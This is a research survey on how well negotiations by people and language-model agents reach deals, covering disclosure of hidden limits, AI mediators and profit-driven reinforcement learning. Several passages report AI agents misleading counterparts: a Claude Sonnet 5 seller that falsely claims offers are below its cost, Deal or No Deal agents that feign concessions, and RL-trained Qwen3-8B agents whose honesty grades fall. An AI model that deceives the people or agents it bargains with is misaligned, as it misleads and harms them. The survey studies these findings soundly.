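Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products. The seller posted a price, and each side could then make a few offers. The researchers did not know anyone's true limit but could infer something about it from the offers. A buyer who offers $150, for instance, is presumably willing to pay at least that much.

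From such clues they estimated the minimum share of profitable deals that failed. For one popular phone, the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8% of negotiations, but only 27.6% ended in a sale, so at least 46% of the profitable deals failed. The minimum was 37% for the median product and ranged from 18% to 54% across all products.

Professionals did better in the roughly 265,000 negotiations at wholesale used-car auctions examined in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020). About 65% ended in a sale, and another 17 to 24% failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Professionals therefore reached a deal in about 73 to 79% of the negotiations where a profitable one existed. The failures cost 12 to 23% of the possible surplus.

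Larsen also calculated that even under the best possible bargaining rules, hidden information would have prevented a profitable sale in 3 to 16% of negotiations, though most of these sales would have produced little surplus. The actual losses were much larger, so hidden information and the incentives it creates can't fully explain them. The traders may have settled into an inefficient equilibrium, or alternating offers may be a poor way to trade cars.

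We can't conclude from these figures that language models bargain better than people. The goods and the spread of values were different. A buyer on eBay can also lose interest or find another seller, whereas an agent in the tournament had no one else to trade with and earned nothing if it walked away.

### Agreement comes late

Bergemann and colleagues' agents could agree in the ninth round without losing anything, so the tournament could not be used to measure the cost of delay. Liang and Xu made delay costly in their supply-contract experiment. A seller produces a good for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. The buyer and seller have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. A profitable contract always exists, so every failure to agree is a deadlock.

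The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Their main results come from 2,160 of these, in which a model negotiated with itself.

To make delay costly, they gave each agent a discount factor, δ, which is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one more round. A profit of π agreed in round t is worth

δ^(t − 1) × π.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit worth $1,000 in the first round is worth $900 in the second and $810 in the third. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth only $160 by the third. Both agents knew both factors.

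In the equilibrium that Liang and Xu calculated, the buyer and seller agree quickly, in an average of 1.25 rounds. If the buyer moves first, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller moves first, it makes an offer that suits a high-demand buyer, who accepts. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. The four combinations of first mover and demand level are equally common, and only this last one takes two rounds.

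The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average. Their contracts contained 95.4% of the attainable surplus before discounting and 66.2% after it. The cost of delay depended on the discount factors:

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Rounds | Surplus before discounting | Surplus after discounting | Lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 95.2% | 74.7% | 20.5% |
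| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 96.1% | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 95.0% | 61.2% | 33.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 95.5% | 65.3% | 30.2% |

The agents therefore lost between 21% and 34% of the attainable surplus to delay. They lost only about 1% to deadlock. In equilibrium, they would have kept more than 95% of the surplus under every setting.

The size of this loss depends heavily on the discount factors the researchers chose. A round between two agents takes seconds, and few businesses would lose a tenth of a contract's value in that time. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. Delay would matter more if, for example, a manager had to approve every offer.

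The extra rounds don't depend on any particular discount factor. When the researchers removed discounting, negotiations lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02. The agents hurried somewhat when delay reduced the value of a deal, but much less than theory predicts.

### Why the agents take so long

Some delay is useful, because holding out can show that a buyer has little to gain. In the equilibrium, high-demand buyers settle in 1.00 rounds on average and low-demand buyers in 1.51. The agents took 2.88 and 3.08 rounds, respectively. Both kinds of buyer took much longer than predicted, and the difference between them was small, so most of the delay probably revealed little about demand.

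Liang and Xu point to the sellers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between the 80 units that suit a high-demand buyer and the 40 that suit a low-demand one. This compromise suited neither kind of buyer, whereas in equilibrium the seller's first offer screens buyers by type.

This can't be the main reason for the delay. Buyers who moved first asked for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so their offers already separated the two types. These negotiations still took 2.97 rounds, compared with 2.99 when the seller moved first. The agents may have been haggling over the payment.

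Holding out can benefit one side even if it reduces the total surplus. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the negotiations took 0.43 rounds longer than when the two models swapped roles. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the surplus as the seller, while GPT-5-mini kept 48% in that role.

More capable models did not settle faster. The companies' flagship models took 3.25 rounds on average and reached contracts worth 98.9% of the surplus before discounting. The weakest group took 2.75 rounds and reached 91.0%. After discounting, both groups were left with about 65%. Discounting reduced Qwen3-Max's result from 98.7% to 50.8% because it took 3.75 rounds.

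Flagship models from different companies reached agreement in all 1,440 of their negotiations, so the high deal rate was not just a result of self-play. When models negotiated with themselves, removing messages lowered the deal rate from 98.9% to 96.4% and raised the average length slightly, to 3.15 rounds. The messages seem to have helped a little, although they were cheap talk.

### When it pays to hide high demand

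A low-demand buyer wants the seller to know that its demand is low, because the seller will then accept a smaller payment. A high-demand buyer may want to pretend to have low demand, but it has to place a smaller order to do so. Whether pretending is worthwhile depends on how the two sides divide the profit.

The best contract for a high-demand buyer is 80 units, which creates a total profit of about $2,160. For a low-demand buyer it is 40 units, which creates about $960. The table shows a high-demand buyer's profit, before discounting, if it orders 80 units honestly or if it pretends to have low demand and orders 40.

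| Buyer's share of the profit | If it is honest | If it pretends to have low demand |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,080 | $720 |
| 40% | $860 | $620 |
| 13% | $280 | $360 |

With a 13% share, for example, the buyer would pay about $2,040 for 40 units and resell them for $2,400. Pretending is profitable only when the buyer's share is small, which happens in equilibrium when the buyer is much less patient than the seller.

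Liang and Xu classified the strategy behind each of the buyers' turns. Low-demand buyers signaled their type in 64.7% of their turns on average, compared with 21.9% for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns, while low-demand buyers showed this pattern in only 1.3%. Both differences are in the direction theory predicts, but imitation was uncommon even among high-demand buyers.

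Imitation was also least common when buyers were impatient, although in theory it should be most common then. Liang and Xu take this as evidence that the buyers did not adjust to the incentive. But the sellers were also more generous than theory predicts, giving buyers about 40% of the surplus instead of 13% when the discount factors were 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller. At that share, a high-demand buyer does better by being honest, as the table shows. The sellers' generosity may therefore explain the low rate of imitation, whether or not the buyers understood the incentive.

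### Deals the agents should have refused

In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, the agents usually recognized when no profitable deal existed. They reached a deal in only about 1% of these cases. Most of the exceptions involved o3 as the buyer:

| Seller facing o3 | Sales below cost where no profitable deal existed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% |
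| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% |
| o3 | 0.0% |

In these cases, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sold below cost to o3 but never to any of the other four models. Their prompts stated their cost and strictly instructed them not to accept a loss and to calculate their profit before acting. They could evidently follow these instructions with most buyers, so something in how o3 bargained must have led them to make losing deals. The high opening prices described earlier can't be the cause, since o3 was buying, but o3 did concede more slowly as a buyer than any other model.

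In the supply-contract experiment, Liang and Xu found that one side lost money in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-level models and none between flagships. Two older models without a built-in reasoning step accounted for most of the losses, with rates of 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also in the weakest group but able to reason before answering, had a rate of 2.9%.

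These losses look more like miscalculations than the result of pressure. In 109 of the 138 losing deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Checking a contract is harder for a buyer, which has to estimate its sales from uncertain demand, than for a seller, which can compare the payment with its production cost.

The 98.9% deal rate in the supply-contract experiment includes these losing deals, which made up about 6.5% of all agreements.

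### The same game with people and models

An agent can also be too accommodating without losing money. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compares agents with people in a controlled experiment. Groups of three traded colored chips, and each player began with ten of every color. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other color, between 10 cents and $1.00. If one player valued a blue chip at 20 cents and another valued it at 90, both could gain if the first traded it to the second for a green chip.

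The players took turns making nine proposals in all, and either of the other two could accept each one. They couldn't send messages. The 216 human participants received any increase in the value of their chips as a bonus. The researchers then repeated the games from the same starting positions with groups of language models, mainly GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, and with groups of Bayesian programs written for this game.

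The table gives the results for games with three colors. The attainable surplus is the largest surplus that someone who knew every player's values could have produced without leaving anyone worse off.

| Players | Share of attainable surplus | Proposer's average gain from an accepted trade | Chips offered for each chip requested in accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
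| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian programs | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o and the human players captured similar shares of the surplus but traded very differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested. GPT-4o offered far more than it requested, and its proposers gained about a third as much from each accepted trade as human proposers did. The GPT-4o players lost little as a group, because the gains went to other copies of the same model. A tougher opponent might have kept those gains, but the researchers did not mix different kinds of players.

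Accepting too quickly can also rule out a better trade later. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by giving away nine of its ten red chips. The next proposal would have earned it $2.00, but it no longer had enough red chips to accept. The researchers found that GPT-4o often missed opportunities like this because it traded so readily.

They also tested two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. About 90% of these models' proposals exchanged one chip for one other chip. Such small trades rarely risked a loss but left most of the possible gains unrealized, and both models captured less of the surplus than GPT-4o or the people did.

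## Does revealing the hidden information remove the losses?

If agents lose deals because they don't know each other's limits, telling them the limits should save those deals. Any failures that remain must have another cause.

In the haggling experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents closed nearly every deal with or without full information, so revealing the hidden information could prevent very few failures. It did not make the agents much faster either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 3.75 rounds with full information and 4.34 without, but GPT-5.5 took slightly longer with it, and Qwen3.5-9B went from 2.29 rounds to 2.84. Agents that know both sides' limits still have to agree on how to split the surplus, which may have taken most of the time.

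Erdogan and colleagues ran a more demanding test with ten models. They kept the rules, instructions and hidden numbers the same, changing only what they told each agent about the others.

| | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of one item | Own limit | Also that a profitable price exists | Both limits |
| Swap of goods | Own values | Also which goods the other side prefers | Both sides' exact values |
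| Auction with three buyers and three sellers | Own limit | Also how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost | Everyone's limits |

Most of their comparisons are between coarse and full disclosure, so even the less informed agents in these comparisons knew that a deal was possible in the sale.

### More deals, but less even ones

The sale used 15 pairs of limits between 20 and 100. Five pairs had a small surplus of up to 15, five had a medium surplus of up to 35, and five had a larger one. Each model negotiated every pair twice, once with the seller opening and once with the buyer, so there were 30 negotiations at each level of disclosure. The researchers repeated these negotiations with a maximum of two, four and six messages.

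Knowing that a deal exists does not guarantee one. Suppose a buyer who values an item at 60 can make only one offer and knows only that the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60. The buyer's best offer is 40, which half of the possible sellers will refuse. If the buyer learns that the cost is 30, it can offer just over 30 and the seller should accept. Full disclosure should therefore prevent these lost deals and give almost all the surplus to the side that makes the offer.

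GPT-5.1 came close to the theoretical prediction when the limit was two messages, which allows one offer and one reply. Under coarse disclosure, the side making the offer should get about 69% of the surplus in completed deals. GPT-5.1 sellers got 68.8% when they made the offer and 27.4% when the buyer did. Under full disclosure, they got 97.3% and 0.4%. The match under coarse disclosure is partly luck, because the 15 pairs were not a random sample, but the change under full disclosure is what one would expect from self-interested bargainers.

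Longer negotiations with GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 followed the same pattern. The last column of the table gives the split that would produce the average Nash score.

| | Disclosure | Deal rate | Nash score of completed deals | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages | Coarse | 70% | 0.84 | 70–30 |
| | Full | 93.3% | 0.24 | 94–6 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Coarse | 80% | 0.89 | 67–33 |
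| | Full | 100% | 0.17 | 96–4 |

With the other side's limit disclosed, GPT-5.1's deadlocks fell from nine in 30 negotiations to two, so not knowing that limit explains most of its failures here. Disclosure worked in the narrow sense that less of the surplus was wasted, since even a lopsided deal wastes none of it. But judged by the Nash score alone, with deadlocks counted as zero, disclosure would appear to have made things much worse.

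Under full disclosure, other models split the surplus more evenly when they could exchange more messages. The average Nash score of Claude Opus 5.5's completed deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six, and GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.06 to 0.83. In theory, the side that opened should have gotten nearly everything even with six messages. All the message limits were even numbers, so the opener could also make the last offer and could hold out until then. Grok 4.7 stayed closer to this prediction. With six messages, its sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer opened.

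Full disclosure also stopped a mistake that had little to do with hidden information, since Claude Sonnet 5 needed only its own limit to avoid it. The model tried to accept a losing deal in eight of 90 negotiations under least disclosure, five under coarse disclosure and none under full disclosure.

### Disclosure helps most when the surplus is thin

In theory, hidden information mainly prevents deals with little surplus. When limits are spread evenly from 20 to 100, the sealed-bid equilibrium described earlier loses every deal with a surplus below 20, including all the thin deals and some of the medium ones. Disclosure should save these deals.

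Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models with each other, using six messages. The table shows how much the average Nash score changed between coarse and full disclosure, in points out of 100, with deadlocks counted as zero.

| Pair | Thin surplus | Medium surplus | Large surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 | +77.7 | +24.2 | +8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +74.4 | +20.0 | +1.7 |
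| Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +64.1 | +21.6 | +5.2 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | +59.9 | −16.2 | −25.4 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +38.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 |
| GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 | +7.7 | +5.2 | −28.4 |

Every pair improved on the thin-surplus deals, and five of the six improved far more on those than on the other deals. This fits the theory well, although each thin-surplus result is based on only five pairs of limits. Some of the improvement may also come from prices that split the surplus more evenly. When the two limits are only a few dollars apart, agents that don't know them can easily settle on a price that gives one side almost all of the surplus.

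One negotiation under least disclosure shows how a deal with a small surplus can fail. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, had a value of 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller noted in its private reasoning that this would earn it 2.6 and decided to push for more. It told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. The buyer inferred that the cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller rejected this, claiming that it was also below its cost, and gave up a profit of 3.6.

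The buyer partly believed the lie, but its last offer was still good enough for a rational seller to drop the bluff and accept. The incentive to misrepresent explains why the seller made the false claim, but not why it kept to the claim when there was nothing left to gain.

### When knowing more destroys trades

In the auctions, full disclosure usually made outcomes worse. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, which they couldn't revise, without seeing anyone else's. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The program stopped at the first pair that didn't meet this condition.

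| Model | Surplus collected, coarse disclosure | Surplus collected, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash collected less under full disclosure. All six combinations of different models also did worse, by 5 to 15 percentage points, so the losses aren't limited to negotiations between copies of the same model.

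The auctions still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair that the program formed had traded, each model would have collected more than 99% of the surplus. Trades failed because sellers on every model asked for more above their costs than they had under coarse disclosure, and buyers on nine of the ten models bid further below their values.

Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and a seller's cost is 40. If neither knows the other's limit, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask for 50, because a greedier price could easily lose the trade. They trade at 60. If both know both limits, the buyer may reason that the seller would accept anything above 40 and bid 45, while the seller reasons that the buyer can pay up to 80 and asks for 75. The bid is below the ask, so they don't trade, and they lose a surplus of 40 that both knew about.

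Each side knows the other's limit and neither has misled the other, but they have failed to agree on the split. Any price between 40 and 80 could be an equilibrium, so neither side can tell from the limits alone which price the other will name.

The losses were concentrated in markets with large surpluses. Where every worthwhile trade had a surplus of at least 35, nine models collected less surplus under full disclosure, and Claude Sonnet 5 collected the same amount. Where at least one worthwhile trade had a surplus of 8 or less, several models completed more trades under full disclosure. Disclosure therefore helped agents complete low-surplus trades in the auctions too, but it also encouraged them to demand more when the surplus was larger.

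For the rationalist account, this means that deals can fail without private information. The auction failures are the miscoordination that Fearon left out and Clifton and colleagues added, but they do not contradict the rest of his argument. In his model, one side makes a demand and the other answers, so once both know the limits, they cannot make conflicting demands. The sale worked in much the same way, and disclosure did save deals there.

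### Using exact values to take more

In the swaps, agents could lose surplus even when they reached a deal. Suppose agent A has two units of X and agent B has two units of Y. A values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55, while B values them at 80 and 20. If they swap everything, A gains 20 and B gains 120, for a total of 140. If A is given B's exact values, it can offer one unit of X for both units of Y. A then gains 65 and B gains 40. B is still better off than with no deal, but the total falls to 105.

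Erdogan and colleagues found that several models made counteroffers of this kind more often under full disclosure. In markets where B had the better opportunity to do this, GPT-6 Sol made an average of 1.50 such counteroffers per negotiation, up from 0.63 under coarse disclosure. B's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the attainable surplus, but A's fell by more than 22. Across all the two-good markets, GPT-6 Sol's total gain fell from 97.7% of the attainable surplus to 90.8%.

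Seeing exact values helped less successful negotiators, because they had been missing good swaps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods to trade, good swaps were harder to find, and nine of the ten models did better under full disclosure.

### A go-between that knows both sides' values

Agents might avoid this problem if only a neutral third party learned the exact values. It could use them to find a good deal without giving either side the means to demand more.

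Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in 30 of the two-good markets. A third copy of the model acted as mediator, with instructions to maximize the two sides' total gain. It proposed one swap, which took place only if both agents privately accepted it. When the mediator had exact values, it achieved close to the largest possible surplus. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better with coarse information than with full information. When the mediator had only limited information, it did worse than direct negotiation because it could not learn more by talking to the agents.

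The comparison changes more than the information, because the mediator also had a different goal and procedure. More importantly, the researchers gave the mediator the true values, which a mediator in practice would usually have to ask for.

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) recruited 344 participants to negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 stepped in after a pair had agreed on a price. It interviewed the buyer and seller separately and in confidence, then proposed a revised contract that replaced the original only if both accepted.

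Both sides accepted the proposed agreement in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposed price matched the original in 73 of the 75, and the improvements came from other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements contained such terms. Participants who used the mediator rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who did not.

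The timing gave people less reason to hide information. A buyer who needs the domain for an imminent product launch will hide this while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer would like best. When asked before the auction, 42% recommended it, compared with 94% of the winners when asked afterwards.

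The mediator intervened only after a deal, so it could not have broken a deadlock. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the study measured satisfaction instead of money. Some of the increase in satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed or from hearing the new terms described as a win for both sides.

### Why honest reports can't be taken for granted

Before a deal, people have much the same reason to lie to a mediator as to each other. In the earlier war example, a weak B will tell a mediator that it is tough if saying so can lower A's demand. B can safely be honest if its report has no effect on the demand, but then the report doesn't help.

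Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, proved a general version of this. When each side's secret concerns only its own costs or resolve, a mediator who depends on their reports can achieve in equilibrium only what the two sides could achieve by talking directly. This holds for any mediation procedure, whether or not the mediator is biased. They noted that economists had reached a similar result for a sealed-bid sale between two people. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also covers mediators.

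A mediator with its own source of information can help. In 1990 the American envoy Robert Gates went to India and Pakistan with intelligence and war-game results suggesting that neither would benefit from a war. The mediator in the swap experiment also had its own information, because the researchers had told it the truth.

Confidentiality can also help when the secret is military strength, which affects what war would be worth to both sides. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) showed that a mediator can do better than direct talks by not revealing that one side is weak. Suppose two sides dispute $100 and war destroys $30 of it. If one is strong and the other weak, the strong side takes the remaining $70. If they are equally strong, each gets $35. A strong side that knows its opponent is weak will refuse an even split, but it will accept $50 if it thinks the opponent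 is at least 57% likely to be strong. The mediator can keep this belief high enough by recommending an even split to most pairs of strong sides and only some unequal pairs. To discourage weak sides from claiming to be strong, the mediator must sometimes refuse to mediate, which leads to war.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested mediation between people, using a computer that followed the best possible rules. Participants were more honest with the computer than with each other, but they did not reach peace more often. If even a few weak players lie, strong players have reason to reject some of the computer's recommendations, and enough of them did so to cancel the benefit.

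Language models might be more honest than the theory assumes, but this varies between models. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials. Another usually came close but bid its exact value in only 3.3% of trials. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents report their preferences to a central system that matched them with, for example, schools or jobs. The agents were truthful much more often than people in comparable experiments. But they were not always more truthful under a system in which honesty is always the best strategy than under one in which lying can help, so incentives alone do not explain their honesty.

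## Does training for profit make agents bluff more and agree less?

Researchers can also use training to test whether agents mislead because of the incentive or out of habit. They reward a model only for profit as it practices bargaining, then compare it with the original model in the same negotiations. If the trained model misleads more, habits it had before training can't explain the increase.

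The method is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same negotiation several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the words and offers from the better attempts more likely. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 admits this in one attempt and sells at 45, but claims a cost of 60 in another and sells at 65. Training will make the false claim more likely, although nobody told the model to lie and the score doesn't measure honesty.

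### Early agents that feigned interest

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side had its own private values for the items. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practiced against a fixed copy of the imitating model to earn more points. Some versions also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue.

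In one conversation, an agent that practiced and planned valued only the two hats. It first asked for the hats and four books, offering the other side a ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books, which were worthless to it, as if making a concession, and got both hats and a perfect score. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this. The people in the training conversations had generally been honest, so the agents probably didn't learn the trick by imitation. But asking for almost everything is an ordinary opening demand, and the researchers did not report how often the agents made these false concessions.

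Harder bargaining led to fewer deals with people. The imitating model reached agreement with 76.5% of its human partners, and the agent that practiced and planned did so with 57.2%. The agent scored more in the deals it completed, 8.0 points out of 10 compared with 6.2, but the two averaged almost the same when failures counted as zero. With the simulated partner it had practiced on, the agent reached agreement more often than the imitating model did. People sometimes preferred getting nothing to giving in to a stubborn opponent, and practice with the simulated partner had not prepared the agent for this.

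### Training one side at a time

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured honesty before and after training. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off to save money. They trained only the buyer in some runs and only the seller in others. They gave the trained agent both price limits, but gave its untrained opponent only its own limit and a range for the trained agent's. The trained agent's reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

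The researchers repeated the training with two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each update to the model. The table compares the trained agents with the original model under the training conditions.

| Trained agent | Price shift in its favor, as a share of the surplus | Change in its honesty grade |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 |
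| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 |

For a bag of rice with limits of $1.65 and $2.55, a shift of 0.46 is worth about 41 cents. When neither side knew the other's limit, the CISPO seller's honesty grade fell even further, by 0.85 on the same 0-to-4 scale.

Profit training made Qwen3-8B about as misleading as larger models that had no special training in bargaining. Before training, its informed agents scored about 2 for honesty, the grade for withholding a limit without misleading anyone. Training lowered that score by 0.72, to roughly 1.3, close to the larger models' scores.

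Training also taught the buyers to use what they knew. In a later test, an untrained Qwen3-8B buyer that knew both limits got about 31% of the surplus in completed deals, while the trained buyers got 65% and 72%.

The sellers' gains came with a lower deal rate, which fell by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. The CISPO seller's average price was also slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. The price is set halfway between the two offers, so any buyer who lost money must have bid above their limit. A more careful buyer would have refused, leaving the seller less to gain from asking so much.

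The results held for goods priced up to $10,000, and honesty also fell when a second grader, GLM 5.2, scored it. But the size of the drop depended partly on how the researchers calculated the reward. They had ranked each agent's attempts by profit and rewarded the rank. When they rewarded the profit itself, the CISPO buyer's drop in honesty halved, from 0.36 to 0.18. They trained no other model, so it is unclear how much the training would change a larger model or one that reasons before it answers.

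### Was it the words or the prices?

A seller can earn more by lying about its costs or by asking for a higher price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested which mattered by having the trained agents negotiate again without messages. They concluded that trained buyers relied on their messages, while trained sellers relied on aggressive offers.

Without messages, the CISPO seller's prices stayed just as high, but its deal rate fell from 76% to 30%. When only the buyer knew both limits, the deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. The messages apparently helped buyers accept prices they would otherwise have refused.

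The evidence for the buyers is weaker. With messages, the CISPO buyer's average price was 22% of the surplus below the midpoint. Without messages, it was only 1% below, but untrained agents settled 21% above the midpoint under the same conditions, so the trained buyer still did much better than they did. The next table shows how far each trained agent's average price moved in its favor, compared with untrained agents under the same rules.

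| Trained agent | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Messages affected the price only for the CISPO buyer, which kept more than half of its advantage without them. These figures are rough because each average comes from at most 80 negotiations.

Removing messages also cut the trained buyers' advantage by about a third when both sides knew both limits. Neither side could mislead the other about its limit in that case, so the messages must have helped in another way, perhaps by putting pressure on the seller.

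The honesty grades may partly reflect prices too, so some of the measured fall in honesty may be a rise in asking prices. In one example, the seller's limit for a bag of salt was $4.52 and the buyer's was $6.17. The untrained seller asked for $5.50 and wrote that it was happy to offer a fair price. A trained seller opened with an equally bland message about finding a fair price, but asked for $7.00. GPT-5.2 gave the untrained seller a 2 and the trained one a 0, the grade for an outright lie about its limit, although the trained seller's opening message made no claim about one.

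Other training experiments also found that agents changed their opening moves. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small-model buyer that, before training, opened at about 96% of its limit (the most it could pay) and revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages. After training, it opened at 36% of its limit and no longer revealed that limit. The buyer learned to conceal its limit and bargain harder, neither of which requires a false statement.

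Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. Before training, the sellers rarely named specific terms in their opening message. After training at a higher learning rate, which allows larger adjustments, the two largest models usually opened with a detailed proposal that strongly favored themselves, then conceded part of it. A seller can make such a proposal without lying. The researchers could not tell whether these openings caused the higher profits.

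### Opponents that can also learn

An opponent that never changes makes bluffing look more profitable than it would be against one that learns. In theory, a buyer who meets many bluffing sellers will stop believing them. An untrained buyer cannot learn to do this, so a trained seller can profit from the same bluff indefinitely.

Training against a fixed opponent can also produce tricks that work only on similar opponents. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers against two GPT models and tested them against a newer GPT model and Claude Sonnet 5. When they trained their smallest seller at ten times the usual learning rate, its average score rose, but mostly because it did better against the newer GPT buyer.

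In another set of runs, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to play both buyer and seller by bargaining with itself instead of with fixed opponents. When neither side knew the other's limit, prices moved in the seller's favor by 0.15 to 0.23 of the surplus. The seller's honesty grade fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, while the buyer's changed little.

The two sides also lost more of the surplus. When only the buyer knew both limits, for example, the CISPO version collected 83% of the surplus, compared with 90% before training. The largest loss was 14 percentage points, when the jointly trained model played the seller against an untrained buyer. When it played both sides, the loss was at most about 8 points.

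Joint training came closest to the theory's setting because each side could adapt to the other. As expected, it led to harder bargaining, more misrepresentation by sellers and more lost deals. But the results only partly match the theory. Buyers in the theory would learn to discount what sellers said, whereas GPT-5.2 graded the trained buyers as slightly more trusting. The theory also doesn't require any lost deals here, since for each item one price would have suited every possible buyer and seller.

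### When training brings more agreement

Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then practiced against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. The researchers did not grade honesty, so their results concern only prices and deals.

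The table shows results against GPT-4.1 when a profitable deal existed. The last column multiplies the other two, which counts failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Stage | Deal rate | Share of surplus in completed deals | Share counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | Original | 70% | 22% | 16% |
| | After imitation | 86% | 41% | 35% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 70% | 20% | 14% |
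| 8B seller | Original | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| | After imitation | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 78% | 32% | 25% |
| 14B buyer | Original | 97% | 23% | 23% |
| | After imitation | 72% | 45% | 32% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 96% | 22% | 21% |
| 14B seller | Original | 97% | 39% | 38% |
| | After imitation | 49% | 58% | 29% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 99% | 40% | 40% |

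Imitating DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled the agents' share of the surplus in most cases, but it made all of them except the 8B buyer less likely to reach a deal. The 14B seller became so selective that it earned less overall. Reinforcement learning then reversed almost all of these changes. Only this later stage tests the effect of a reward, since the models had already learned to bargain hard through imitation.

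Bergemann and colleagues blame the design of the reward. An agent could earn up to 1 point for its share of the surplus and up to 1.5 points for issuing valid commands and making consistent offers. It earned no surplus points if it walked away or accepted a loss. For example, a seller with a cost of $100 should walk away from a buyer who can pay at most $80, but selling at $80 would have earned it just as many points.

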